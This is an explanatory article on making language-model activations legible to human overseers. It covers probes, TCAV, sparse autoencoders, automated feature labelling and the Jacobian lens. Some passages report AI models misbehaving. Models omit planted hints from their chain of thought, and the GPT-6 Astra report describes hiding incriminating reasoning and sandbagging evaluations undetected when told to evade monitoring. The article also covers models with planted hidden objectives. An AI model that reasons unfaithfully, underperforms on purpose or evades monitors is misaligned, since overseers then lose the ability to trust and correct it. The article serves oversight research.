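# Making the Internal States of AI Models Legible to Human Overseers

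## What does it mean for a model's internal states to be legible to an overseer?

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies how a neural network arrives at its outputs. It is needed because people specify how a model learns but not what it learns, as the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains. A finished model therefore contains billions of numbers that nobody wrote. As it runs, it computes many more, and these are its internal states. Making them legible means putting them in a form that a person can read and reason with, such as a label, a sentence, a score or a diagram. An overseer is a person responsible for judging, approving, correcting or stopping what a model does.

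A legible explanation of a model can still be false, and reading it may not improve anyone's decisions. People easily assume that a legible explanation is also accurate, and that an accurate one is also useful.

### Tokens, layers, activations and directions

A language model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a list of numbers. The lists then pass through a stack of layers. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) describes two components in each layer. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and the multi-layer perceptron (MLP) transforms each token's list separately. The network adds both results to the list it already had, so the list after layer 20 is the original list plus everything those 20 layers added. After the last layer, the model converts the final list into a score for every possible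 next token.

The list of numbers for one token at one layer is called an activation. In a model with 60 layers and 5,000 numbers per list, a 30-token question produces 1,800 activations, or nine million numbers.

Researchers get meaning out of an activation mostly by treating it as a point in space and asking how far it lies along some direction. A toy case needs only three numbers. Suppose the activation is (2, 1, 0), and suppose researchers have found that the direction (0.8, 0.6, 0), an arrow of length one, tracks whether a text is about money. They multiply the matching entries and add up:

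2 × 0.8 + 1 × 0.6 + 0 × 0 = 2.2

The whole activation has a length of about 2.24, so almost all of it lies along the money direction. Another activation, (−0.6, 0.8, 3), contains a larger number, but its score is −0.48 + 0.48 + 0 = 0, which on this reading means the text has nothing to do with money. To interpret a score of 2.2, researchers need to compare it with the scores of texts that are about money and texts that are not.

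The assumption behind this arithmetic, that concepts correspond to directions, is called the linear representation hypothesis. If it holds, adding a concept's direction to an activation should also push the model's behaviour towards that concept, and for some concepts it does. Barez and colleagues consider the hypothesis a useful approximation rather than a law, because researchers have also found representations that no single direction captures. To find the directions that correspond to concepts, researchers use small classifiers called probes and large learned dictionaries called sparse autoencoders.

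All this would be simpler if each number in the list stood for one thing. Such a number is loosely called a neuron, though researchers use the word only for lists whose entries the network processes separately, as in an MLP. Neurons with one clear meaning seem to be rare in large language models. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, gives the illustration of a neuron that responds to city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names.

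The leading explanation is superposition, in which the network stores more features (recognisable properties of the input) than it has numbers to store them in. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, produced the effect in a network small enough to inspect completely. They had it store five features of unequal importance in two numbers, so that each stored feature was a direction in a plane, and varied how often each feature occurred. When features were common, the network stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, arranged as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

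This arrangement makes features interfere with one another. Neighbouring corners of a pentagon lie 72 degrees apart, so if one feature is present at strength 1, a reading along its neighbour's direction gives about 0.31 even though the neighbour is absent. The network can tolerate or filter out that error as long as the two features seldom occur together. In spaces with thousands of dimensions, it can fit many more features per dimension with little interference, because the number of almost perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. But a reader who inspects one number at a time will find a mixture of unrelated features.

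Elhage and colleagues cautioned that it was very unclear how far their toy results carry over to real networks. Four years later, Barez and colleagues still class superposition in large language models as a hypothesis, since neurons with mixed meanings can arise in other ways too. Under any of these accounts, the overseer faces much the same practical problem, because the meaningful units are not labelled and somebody has to find them.

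### Why not just read the model's reasoning?

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. This chain of thought is in ordinary language, so anyone can read it without the arithmetic above. But the model generates it token by token, like the rest of its output, and nothing in that process guarantees that it mentions everything that influenced the answer.

*Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (Mehta, 2026) tested whether 11 models would mention, in their reasoning, hints planted in multiple-choice questions. One hint, for example, was a remark that a user who is usually correct believes the answer is B. Every hint pointed to a wrong answer. In the trials, run in December 2025, models asked only to think step by step mentioned the hint in 394 of 1,908 cases (20.7%). Telling them that someone was monitoring their reasoning made no significant difference (21.8%). Explicitly instructing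 them to report hints raised the rate to 100%, but they then also reported hints in 68.2% of control trials that contained none.

The 20.7% figure covers all trials, including those in which the model ignored the hint and answered correctly, where there was no influence to conceal. It therefore doesn't measure the rate of concealment. Mehta also detected mentions by matching keywords, which is a crude method. The experiment supports only the narrower claims that a model can follow a hint to a wrong answer without mentioning it, and that asking for fuller reports produces false ones.

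The problem persists in newer models. OpenAI's *Safety overview* for GPT-6 Astra, published on 3 September 2026, reported that the model was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra had more control over its chain of thought and was less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers told it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected. Most of these findings come from such adversarial tests, and OpenAI judged Astra less likely than Sol to break safety and security restrictions overall. Still, OpenAI concluded that developers need auditing techniques that go beyond the chain of thought.

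The architecture of future models may increase that need. Astra uses looped Transformers, which can send activations through the same layers repeatedly before producing a token, so the model can do more computation without writing any text. Fortune (2026) reported that several safety experts were less worried about Astra itself than about the precedent, because other companies might extend the design until a model's reasoning steps were completely opaque to people.

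Overseers can examine a model's activations for information that the model may represent but never write down. But people can't read activations directly, and translating them into a readable form can introduce new errors.

### From internal state to decision

Overseeing a model through its internals involves four things: the internal state, the explanation a tool produces from it, the reader's understanding of that explanation, and the reader's decision. An invented example shows how they depend on one another.

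A company lets an AI agent pay its suppliers, and a clerk named Ana must approve every payment above €10,000. An invoice arrives from a familiar supplier with a new bank account number, a common sign of fraud. The agent writes that the invoice matches the purchase order and recommends payment. But the agent's activation at the last token of the account number lies far along a direction that tracks mismatched details. A tool translates this activation into the sentence "The account number differs from the one on file." Ana reads it, calls the supplier and stops the payment.

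Suppose instead that the tool reads the activation at the supplier's name. It correctly reports that the supplier is familiar. Ana understands the report and sensibly approves, but that activation did not contain the information she needed.

The tool can also read the right activation but explain it incorrectly, for example as "The account number matches the one on file." Ana understands the explanation and acts reasonably on it, and the money goes to a thief. The explanation has failed, and she could not have detected the error from the sentence alone.

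The explanation may also be true but useless to the overseer because she doesn't understand it. It might read "direction 48,112: 2.2; direction 9,071: 1.7", or she might take "account" to mean the supplier's customer account rather than its bank account. Even if she understands that the bank details have changed, she may still let the payment through because she has 200 approvals to finish by noon or because the software gives her no way to stop one.

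An explanation is *faithful* if it is true of what the model represents or computes. It is *legible* if the reader can understand it and reason with it. It is *useful* if the reader makes better decisions with it than without it, so establishing usefulness requires comparing the two. If Ana had already spotted the new number on the invoice, the tool's explanation would have been faithful and legible but not useful.

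*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes between an explanation's faithfulness, or how accurately it describes the model's computation, and its plausibility, or how convincing it is to people. The paper warns that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. Faithfulness is much harder to check than plausibility because nobody has a correct description of the computation to compare against. Researchers therefore use indirect tests, but *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that these tests rest on different assumptions and that their results can vary across tasks and models.

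Outside invented cases, too, a model's stated reasoning can be related to its computation while an overseer fails to judge that reasoning correctly. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which a model looked for security flaws in code and wrote out its reasoning. Removing a direction in the model's activations that tracked whether the reasoning identified a flaw changed the verdict in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 for random directions. This is borderline statistical evidence that the stated reasoning was related to the computation. A jury of three AI models then graded the analyses using the code, the reasoning, the answer and the reference answer. The jury agreed with the human labels 42% of the time, while always answering "correct" would have scored 53%. Two people with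 the same materials agreed with each other moderately well, so the information was there and the AI jury failed to use it.

An explanation can be entirely faithful and still make a human reader's judgment worse. Wortman Vaughan and Wallach's *A Human-Centered Agenda for Intelligible Machine Learning* describes an experiment in which they and their collaborators asked people to estimate apartment prices with the help of a simple formula. Some participants saw the formula with its weights, and others saw only its predictions. The formula was the model itself, so showing it was a faithful explanation, and participants who saw a two-feature version were the best at guessing what the model would predict. But seeing the weights made people worse at noticing the model's large mistakes. The evidence pointed to information overload as the cause.

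### Three levels of evaluation

A test of one link is therefore poor evidence about another, so readers need to know what researchers measured when they claim that a method makes models "interpretable". *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) criticized the field for relying largely on "you'll know it when you see it" and proposed three levels of evaluation.

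The most demanding level is *application-grounded* evaluation, in which real users perform real tasks. For example, doctors diagnose patients with and without the explanation, and researchers count the errors. Doshi-Velez and Kim add a comparison with how much an explanation written by another person would have helped. Only this level tests the decision directly, but it is slow and expensive.

*Human-grounded* evaluation uses human participants but simplifies the task, so that laypeople can stand in for specialists. In forward simulation, participants see an input and an explanation and predict the model's output. In counterfactual simulation, they say what would have to change in the input for the output to change. Both test understanding. In a third design, people choose which of two explanations they find better. This measures plausibility, which carries the danger that Jacovi and Goldberg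 saw in it.

*Functionally-grounded* evaluation involves no people. Researchers choose a formal proxy for quality, such as how few features an explanation uses, and optimise it. This approach is weak unless earlier experiments with people have shown that the proxy tracks something people need. Tests in which an AI agent reads the explanation in place of a person also belong in this category, even when the task is realistic, because they don't show whether a person would have done the same.

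### Who the overseers are

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as deliberate activity to reduce the risks of an AI system, in which people monitor its operation and intervene when necessary. It stresses that intervention requires both the understanding to recognise a problem and the power to act on it. It also describes oversight as work that an organisation divides among several people: an operator checks individual outputs, a domain expert reviews borderline cases, developers follow the system's behaviour over time, and a compliance officer monitors communication between operators and developers.

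These people need different things from the same internal state. In *Psychological Foundations of Explainability and Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Broniatowski (2021) argues that designers have to ask "explainable or interpretable for whom?" He gives the example of a car's "check engine" light. A technical explanation would be that the car's software has detected irregularities in the fuel flow, but the driver needs to know to take the car to a mechanic.

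Researchers who audit a model before release are among the overseers best equipped to interpret technical evidence. They know what an activation is, can spend hours or days on one puzzling behaviour, and can run further experiments when an explanation looks doubtful. A list of scores along directions in the model's activation space may therefore serve them well. Their decisions can affect whether a model is used at all. For Astra, OpenAI introduced an alignment evaluation that could block even internal use.

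Like Ana, operators often know their own field, such as radiology or accounts payable, better than any researcher does, but may know nothing about neural networks. Doshi-Velez and Kim point out that a decision at a hospital bedside leaves little time to study an explanation, and a reader's expertise determines which parts of it she can handle as single units. A value of 2.2 along a direction means nothing to an operator like Ana. Repetition is also a hazard. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026), a three-month study of people reviewing AI output, argues that approving output out of habit provides no oversight.

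Ordinary users have the least time and the widest range of skill. Anthropic analysed about 400,000 sessions with its coding agent, Claude Code, from about 235,000 people, partly to find out whether people without formal coding experience could direct it through complex technical work. Many users do not check each step. According to The Decoder, new users let Claude Code run with fully automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and more experienced users give it even more freedom. In such sessions, the agent acts before anyone could read an explanation.

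## How are internal states matched to concepts people already have?

The tool that helped Ana relied on a direction that tracked mismatched details, and somebody had to find that direction and name it. Researchers can choose a concept first and search the activations for a direction that tracks it. Or they can use an algorithm to split the activations into features without specifying any concepts in advance, then work out what each feature responds to. The first method finds only the concepts researchers chose to look for, while the second can find features nobody expected, but the names given to those features are guesses that need testing.

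### Choosing the concept first

The simplest tool for a chosen concept is a linear probe, a small classifier that reads one property from activations. To build one for Ana's company, researchers would collect a few hundred invoices whose details match the company's records and a few hundred whose details don't. They would run the agent on each invoice, save the activation at a fixed layer and token, and train the classifier to tell the two groups apart. The classifier learns one weight for each number in the activation. These weights form a direction, so the classifier scores a new invoice with the same arithmetic as the money example in the previous section. It then adds a constant and converts the total into a probability.

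The researchers would then test the probe on invoices they had held back. High accuracy would show that a linear classifier can separate the two groups using the activation, but not that the probe detects the intended concept. If most of the mismatched invoices came from new suppliers, the probe may have learned to detect new suppliers, and testing it on more invoices with the same pattern would not expose the mistake. To check for this, the researchers would need to test it on mismatched invoices from old suppliers and matching ones from new suppliers.

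Individual scores can also mislead. *The SuperActivator Mechanism* (Goldberg, Stein and colleagues, 2025) examined concept directions in models that process images and text. In a photograph of a dog reflected in a car mirror, the directions for "animal" and "person" both gave fairly high scores in the same region, although the picture contained no person. Many of the tokens covering the car scored no higher on "car" than the background did. On one image dataset, even at the best layers, only about 40% of the tokens that belonged to a concept scored above the 98th percentile of tokens that did not. The highest scores were much more reliable. On everyday photographs, a detector that used only those reached 0.83 out of 1 on a measure of accuracy, compared with 0.67 for one that averaged over all tokens. An overseer can therefore use a very high score as evidence that a concept is present, but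 a moderate score is only weak evidence.

Developers can also build chosen concepts into a model during training, as in concept bottleneck models. Probes have the advantage of working on models that already exist.

### Is the concept present, or does the model use it?

A probe shows that information is present in an activation, but the model may not use it. Ana's agent could represent the changed account number and still base its recommendation entirely on the purchase order. Ana would want to know about the change either way, but an auditor asking why the agent recommended payment needs to know which information affected the recommendation.

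*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV), a method for matching a network's internal states to concepts people already have. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether an image classifier relies on stripes to recognise zebras. She collects photographs of striped things and a set of random photographs, runs the network on both, and trains a linear classifier to separate their activations at one layer. The concept activation vector is the direction perpendicular to the boundary between the two groups, pointing towards the striped side.

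She then takes a zebra photograph and calculates how the network's zebra score would change if its activation moved slightly in that direction:

sensitivity = (gradient of the zebra score) · (concept activation vector)

The gradient lists how fast the zebra score rises as each number in the activation increases. If each activation has three numbers, a gradient of (0.5, −0.2, 0.3) and a concept vector of (0.8, 0.6, 0) have a dot product of 0.40 − 0.12 + 0 = 0.28. The result is positive, so a small push towards "striped" would raise the zebra score. The TCAV score is the fraction of zebra photographs for which the result is positive, so 80 out of 100 gives a score of 0.8. Only the sign of each result matters, so a tiny influence counts as much as a large one.

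Any two sets of photographs, even random ones, produce some vector. Kim and colleagues therefore repeated the training, typically 500 times, with different random photographs, and kept a concept only if its scores differed consistently from 0.5. In one widely used network, this check removed a spurious finding that dotted patterns mattered for recognising zebras.

To test TCAV against a known answer, Kim and colleagues trained networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with captions written into the images. The proportion of wrong captions varied between networks. Each network could learn to rely on the picture, the caption or both, and the researchers used its accuracy on pictures without captions to determine which. The TCAV scores for cabs and cucumbers closely matched this evidence. The team also showed 50 crowdworkers saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect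 a network's output. The crowdworkers correctly identified whether the picture or the caption mattered more only 52% of the time, where guessing would give 50%, and they were very confident about as often when wrong as when right. They never saw TCAV scores, so the experiment did not test whether people would interpret those correctly.

A concept vector also picks up whatever else its examples have in common. When Kim and colleagues made a vector from photographs of CEOs and used it to sort pictures of stripes, pinstripes ranked first, probably because of the suits CEOs wear. This can help reveal a bias in the examples, but it also means that a vector's name describes what the researcher intended to collect, not necessarily what the vector represents.

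### Finding the features first

Someone who doesn't know which concepts to look for can train a sparse autoencoder (SAE). An SAE has two parts. The encoder turns an activation *x* into a long list of feature strengths *z*, most of them zero. The decoder holds a dictionary with one direction per feature. It multiplies each direction by its strength and adds the results to produce a reconstruction *x̂*. In the classic version, training minimises

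loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₘ)

The first term, the reconstruction error, is the sum of the squared differences between the original and rebuilt numbers. The second is a sparsity penalty, which grows when more features are used or when they are used more strongly. The number λ sets how heavily this penalty counts.

The activation (2, 1, 0) from the previous section shows the trade-off. Suppose the dictionary contains the money direction (0.8, 0.6, 0) as well as (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0). The money feature alone, at strength 2.2, gives (1.76, 1.32, 0), with a squared error of 0.16. The other two features, at strengths 2 and 1, reconstruct the activation perfectly, but their strengths add up to 3. If λ is 0.5, the money feature has the lower loss, at 0.16 + 1.1 = 1.26 compared with 1.5 for the pair. If λ is 0.1, the pair has the lower loss, at 0.30 compared with 0.38. The features an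 SAE finds therefore depend partly on λ, which the researcher chooses.

Many newer SAEs replace the penalty with a fixed limit on how many features they can use for each activation. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026), the limit was 64. The SAE dictionary for GPT-2, a small model from 2019, had 3,072 features, four times the 768 numbers in each activation.

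Neither objective refers to meaning. Researchers hope that sparse features will be meaningful because, if the superposition hypothesis is right, a network stores many features but only a few occur in any one text. After training, each feature has only a number, such as 1,432, and someone still has to find out what it responds to.

### How a feature gets its name

Dictionaries are too large for people to label by hand, so researchers have language models do it. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) describes the procedure that Anthropic used:

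1. Run the target model on a large body of text and collect passages in which the feature is active.
2. Show these passages to a language model and ask it to write a label.
3. Give the label to a language model and ask it to predict how strongly the feature will respond to other passages.
4. Calculate the correlation between the predicted and actual responses. This is the label's score.

Other researchers simplify the third step to a yes-or-no question. In *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026), a judge model received a label, 10 examples that strongly activated the feature, and 15 random examples, and marked which of the 25 fitted the label.

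An invented example with the same numbers shows how much the score depends on the passages chosen for comparison. Suppose a feature in Ana's payment agent responds when a supplier's bank details have changed. One language model labels it "text about payments", and another labels it "changed bank details". With the first label, the judge marks all 10 activating passages and one random passage that happens to mention a salary. So 10 of the 11 marked passages are correct (a precision of 0.91), and the judge has found all 10 activating passages (a recall of 1). The F1 score combines the two:

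F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.91 × 1 / 1.91 = 0.95

With the second label, the judge misses one activating passage and marks no random ones, so precision is 1, recall is 0.9, and F1 is again 0.95.

If 15 passages about ordinary payments to unchanged accounts replace the random ones, a judge using the first label marks all 25 passages, and precision falls to 0.40. Using the second label, the judge marks nine activating passages and one of the 15 others.

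| Label | F1 with random passages | F1 with ordinary payments |
|---|---|---|
| "text about payments" | 0.95 | 0.57 |
| "changed bank details" | 0.95 | 0.90 |

A label such as "text about payments" can score well just because random text seldom resembles the feature's examples. Ana would find that label useless, since everything she reads is about payments.

### Can people tell what activates a unit?

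These scores measure how well a language model can use a label. Researchers had earlier tested how well people could use explanations of image-recognition networks. A common way to explain one unit of such a network was to generate a synthetic image by adjusting pixels until the unit responded as strongly as possible. *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) tested whether these images helped. Participants studied reference images for a unit and then chose which of two new photographs would activate it strongly, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. They were right 82% of the time with synthetic images and 92% of the time with ordinary photographs that strongly activated the unit. They also answered faster with the photographs, which had been included only as a baseline. The main experiment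 had just 10 participants, but a second one with 23 replicated the result and found no significant difference between experts and laypeople.

Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, tested whether people could tell which part of a photograph mattered to a unit's activation. They showed participants two copies of a photograph, each with a patch covered in a different place, and asked which copy still activated the unit strongly. Participants with synthetic references were right 68% of the time, and those with other kinds of references 66–67%. Participants without references were right 60% of the time, presumably because they could often guess which objects mattered. The references therefore added only six to eight percentage points, a gain that could not have been measured without the group that received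 none.

The largest of these studies also found the most serious problem, which is that people learned to recognise a unit's most extreme examples but understood much less about its behaviour in general. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) collected over 130,000 responses about 767 units in nine networks. With photographs as references, people were right about 80% of the time, and they did no better on newer or larger networks than on one from almost a decade earlier. The two test photographs were those that activated the unit most and least in the entire dataset. A further test on two of the networks used slightly less extreme photographs, from the 99th percentile of activations. Accuracy fell sharply, and with synthetic references it fell almost to chance.

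Later tests on language models suggest that SAE features are easier to understand than individual neurons. In *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024), crowdworkers rated random SAE features at 52.8 out of 100 for interpretability and random neurons at 32.6. But these ratings only measure whether people felt they could interpret the feature.

*Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) tested this more directly with an intruder task, which Doshi-Velez and Kim class as a form of forward simulation. Participants saw a group of passages and tried to pick out the only one that did not activate a given feature. Across 56 features, they succeeded 65% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. When the passages came from the strongest activations, they succeeded 78% of the time. Accuracy was lower for weaker activations but still well above chance, so the problem from the vision studies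 appears here in a milder form. When language models did the same task, the features ranked in much the same order as they did for people (a correlation of 0.85). This is good evidence that a language model can stand in for people in identifying which features are easiest to understand.

The intruder task tests the feature without using a label. *SAEExplainer* (2026) tested whether people could use labels to identify the texts that activate a feature. Three annotators each saw 50 labels and, for each one, chose which of two texts activated the feature. The other text was similar in meaning but did not activate it. With labels from the best method, they chose correctly 43.67 times out of 50 on average, or 87%. People can evidently use a good label to distinguish a text that strongly activates a feature from a similar one that doesn't activate it. The test can't show much more than that, because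 it had only three annotators and included no weakly activating texts.

Such tests are small because they take people a long time. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), participants needed an average of 25 minutes to work through two features of a vision SAE, even with a simplified scoring scale. At that rate, one person would need 640 hours to work through the 3,072 features in Delisle and Tan's GPT-2 dictionary. Language models will have to do nearly all of the labelling and checking, with people examining only a sample.

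### Where labels go wrong

Some labels are so broad that they exclude almost nothing. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) reproduces an automatically generated label for a feature in a small Llama model. The label would fit most English prose, since it lists conversational and narrative fragments, idioms, filler words, references to people and places, prepositions, pronouns, conjunctions and auxiliary verbs.

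Other labels sound precise but describe the wrong category. *ConceptViz* (2025), which presents an interactive tool for exploring features, describes a user who was looking for features related to superheroes. The user tested a nearby feature on new text and found that it responded to Harry Potter but not to Hercules, which suggested that it tracked entertainment franchises. The examples that activated the feature most strongly would not have been enough to show this, because many superheroes belong to franchises. The user had to think of a case that fit only one of the two categories.

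Better labels can't help if the features themselves are unstable. When researchers enlarge a dictionary, one feature often splits into several narrower ones, as Anthropic researchers reported in 2023. A "payments" feature might become "invoices", "salaries" and "refunds", and no dictionary size is obviously correct. Even at a fixed size, training runs that start from different random points produce different features. Delisle and Tan cite an earlier finding that about 70% of features differed between two such runs.

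In several models, Delisle and Tan found that the features most important to the model were less likely than others to recur when the SAE was trained again. They measured a feature's importance by how much worse the model predicted text without it. In GPT-2, an average of 47 of the 50 most important features had no match in a second run, compared with about 27 of 50 features chosen at random. They traced this to a few abnormally large numbers in the activations, which make most of the variation lie along a single direction. An SAE can rebuild that direction from many combinations of features, and each run produces a different combination. When they removed the direction before training, the share of top features that recurred rose from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5% in the affected models. Across the whole dictionary, though, between 32% and 56% of features still had no match. A label may accurately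 describe what such a feature responds to, but the feature may be a product of one training run, and an overseer may learn little from it about the concepts the model uses.

*When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* points out that automatic labels are based entirely on the texts that activate a feature, so they don't show how it influences the model's behaviour. Munigety (2026), in *From Correlation to Cause*, tested this influence in GPT-2 with sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right continuation is "Mary". An SAE produced features that responded very strongly to particular names. Removing one of them weakened the model's preference for the right name, but removing 15 at once still left it correct on 98% of the sentences. The model hardly needed these features, even though they were easy to name. The most selective features also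 tended to have the least effect. This is one preprint by a single researcher on a small, old model, so the exact figures may not generalise.

### Agents that test competing labels

The user who tried Hercules was testing a label, and language models can now run such tests automatically. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) describes an agent that proposes several labels for the same feature and looks for cases where they fail. For each label, the agent writes 12 passages that should activate the feature and 12 similar ones that should not. It runs them through the target model, scores the label on seven measures, and revises it based on the weakest results.

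The agent found that one feature responded mainly to informal French, although its original label described expressions of knowledge and understanding about technology and troubleshooting. For another feature, competing labels, including "coding snippets and equations" and one about medical research, stayed nearly tied, and the agent reported that no single label was adequate. A standard pipeline would have printed one of them with no warning that it was inadequate. The agent also records its tests, so an overseer can check which comparisons a label passed.

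The overall results are less convincing than these cases. A revised label ranked above the original for 64% of features when GPT-4o mini ran the agent, 79% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83% with Claude 4 Sonnet. But each original label competed against up to four revisions, and with four, a random ranking would put a revision first 80% of the time. The agent also revised its labels to do well on the same seven measures that decided the ranking, and no people used the labels. Stronger models than these three now exist and may write better tests. To show that the method works, researchers would need to compare one final label with one original on passages the agent had not seen, preferably with human readers.

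### What are SAEs good for?

A simple probe may be the better tool if the features are unstable and the labels uncertain. In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported disappointing results from SAEs on practical tasks and said it would make SAE research a lower priority. In one test, the team tried to detect harmful intent in users' requests, including types of request absent from the training data. Ordinary linear probes were almost perfect. Detectors using about 20 SAE features did well on familiar types of request but clearly worse on unfamiliar ones. Probes trained on the SAE's reconstructions also did worse than probes trained on the original activations, which suggests that the SAE had discarded relevant information.

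Delisle and Tan's results show how easily such a loss can go unnoticed. One of their SAEs accounted for 99.96% of the variation in a model's activations, but almost all of that variation lay along the single dominant direction, and the SAE missed 33% of the rest.

Peng, Movva and colleagues replied later in 2025 with *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts*. They argued that the negative results came from tasks in which researchers already knew the concept, and that SAEs are useful when nobody knows what to look for. This concedes most of DeepMind's point, because researchers who can collect examples of a concept, such as harmful requests, should still train a probe. But they can't collect examples of a behaviour they haven't thought of. Researchers also use SAE-like features to build attribution graphs, which trace how features influence one another.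 These graphs need many features, which a probe for one concept can't supply.

The case for discovery then depends on whether SAEs find things nobody specified. Wu and Che (2026), in *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models*, tested this by planting three odd objectives, such as promoting a fictional dessert brand, in each of two models. They built a shared dictionary from other models, used it to reconstruct as much of the altered model's activations as possible, and trained a second SAE on what was left over. They did this three times on each model, from different random starting points, and the feature for the planted behaviour ranked first in all six runs. An ordinary SAE, tried on one of the two models, did not rank it first. The SAE was good at discovery only after the researchers had removed what the model had in common with others. Even then, Wu and Che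 treat each automatically generated name as a hypothesis, to be checked on new examples and by changing the feature to see whether the behaviour changes.

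## How are internal states translated into words and sentences?

A sparse autoencoder splits an activation into features, and someone then has to name each one. Other methods translate the whole activation at once. The simplest of these produce a list of words, using the same components that the target model uses to choose its next token. More elaborate methods train a second language model to write sentences about the activation.

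### From an activation to a list of words

A language model scores each possible next token by multiplying its final activation by a fixed table of numbers, the unembedding matrix. These scores are called logits. The logit lens applies the same matrix to an activation from an earlier layer, skipping the layers in between, and lists the tokens with the highest scores.

This works fairly well in the last few layers, because each layer adds to the existing activation rather than replacing it. It works less well in earlier layers, where the same concept may lie along a different direction. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) corrected for this with the Jacobian lens (J-lens), which first converts the activation into the representation used by the last layer.

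To find the right conversion, the researchers measured how small changes spread through the model. If one number in an activation at layer ℓ rises slightly, every number in the last layer may change a little in response. A table of these rates of change is a Jacobian. The researchers computed it for the effect on the same token and on every later token in the text, then averaged the results over many tokens in 1,000 prompts:

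J_ℓ = average of ∂h(last layer, token t′) / ∂h(layer ℓ, token t), for all t′ ≥ t

The lens uses this average to score the vocabulary:

lens(h) = softmax(W_U × norm(J_ℓ × h))

Here h is the activation and W_U is the unembedding matrix. The norm step is a rescaling the model always applies before unembedding, and softmax turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. If J_ℓ left every activation unchanged, the formula would be the logit lens.

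A toy version of Ana's payment agent shows the difference. Suppose its activations have only two numbers and its vocabulary has only two words. The unembedding matrix uses the first number as the score for "payment" and the second as the score for "fraud". An activation of (2, 1) from a middle layer then gives "payment" a score of 2 and "fraud" a score of 1, so the logit lens ranks "payment" first. But suppose the average Jacobian for that layer has the rows (0.2, 0.5) and (0.9, 0.1). Leaving out the rescaling, the J-lens scores are

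payment: 0.2 × 2 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.9

fraud: 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 1 = 1.9

The J-lens ranks "fraud" first, because the first number at this layer mostly affects the second number at the end.

Averaging over many texts matters because an activation can affect the output in ways specific to one text. If the model is asked how many legs a spider has, representing "spider" makes the answer "8" more likely. In most other texts, it doesn't make "8" more likely, but it does make the word "spider" more likely to appear at some point. Averaging largely removes the first effect and keeps the second. In this sense, the J-lens lists words that the model is poised to produce, whether or not it produces them in the current text.

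### What the J-lens finds

Gurnee and colleagues ran most of their experiments on Claude Sonnet 4.5. In one, the model had to complete the sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". In the middle layers, the J-lens listed "spider", a word that appears in neither the sentence nor the answer. The researchers then tested whether the model was using this intermediate step. Each word in the vocabulary has its own J-lens direction at each layer. They measured how far the activation lay along the directions for "spider" and "ant", then swapped the two amounts and left the rest of the activation unchanged. The model's answer changed from 8 to 6.

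Across 50 questions of this kind, swapping the unspoken step for a random alternative from the same category made the matching answer rank first in 70% of trials on Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and in 54% on the smaller Haiku 4.5. The lens can also show several steps in order. When Opus 4.5 calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the number 21 reached the top of the list first, then 42 in later layers, and then the answer, 49.

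The model can hold words in this form while it writes about something else. Sonnet 4.5 was asked to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about an old painting. It copied the sentence, and partway through the word "crookedly", the J-lens listed "orange" and sometimes "lemon". In the final layers, the list switched to the next piece of the word being copied.

At any one token and layer, only about 25 J-lens directions are active above chance. The researchers use "J-space" to mean the set of activations that can be built by adding up a small number of J-lens directions, usually no more than 25. The part of a real activation that lies in the J-space accounts for at most 10% of the variation, but it has a disproportionate effect on what the model can report. The researchers split the representations of various concepts into the part inside the J-space, typically 6–7% of the variation,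 and the remainder. They then asked the model to think of something, such as a sport, and name it, and tried to replace its choice with another. Using only the part inside the J-space put the replacement among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they used the remainder, adjusted to the same overall strength.

Other computations bypass the J-space. In one experiment, researchers swapped the J-lens directions for "Spanish" and "French" while the model read a Spanish passage. When asked what language the passage was in, the model answered French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish.

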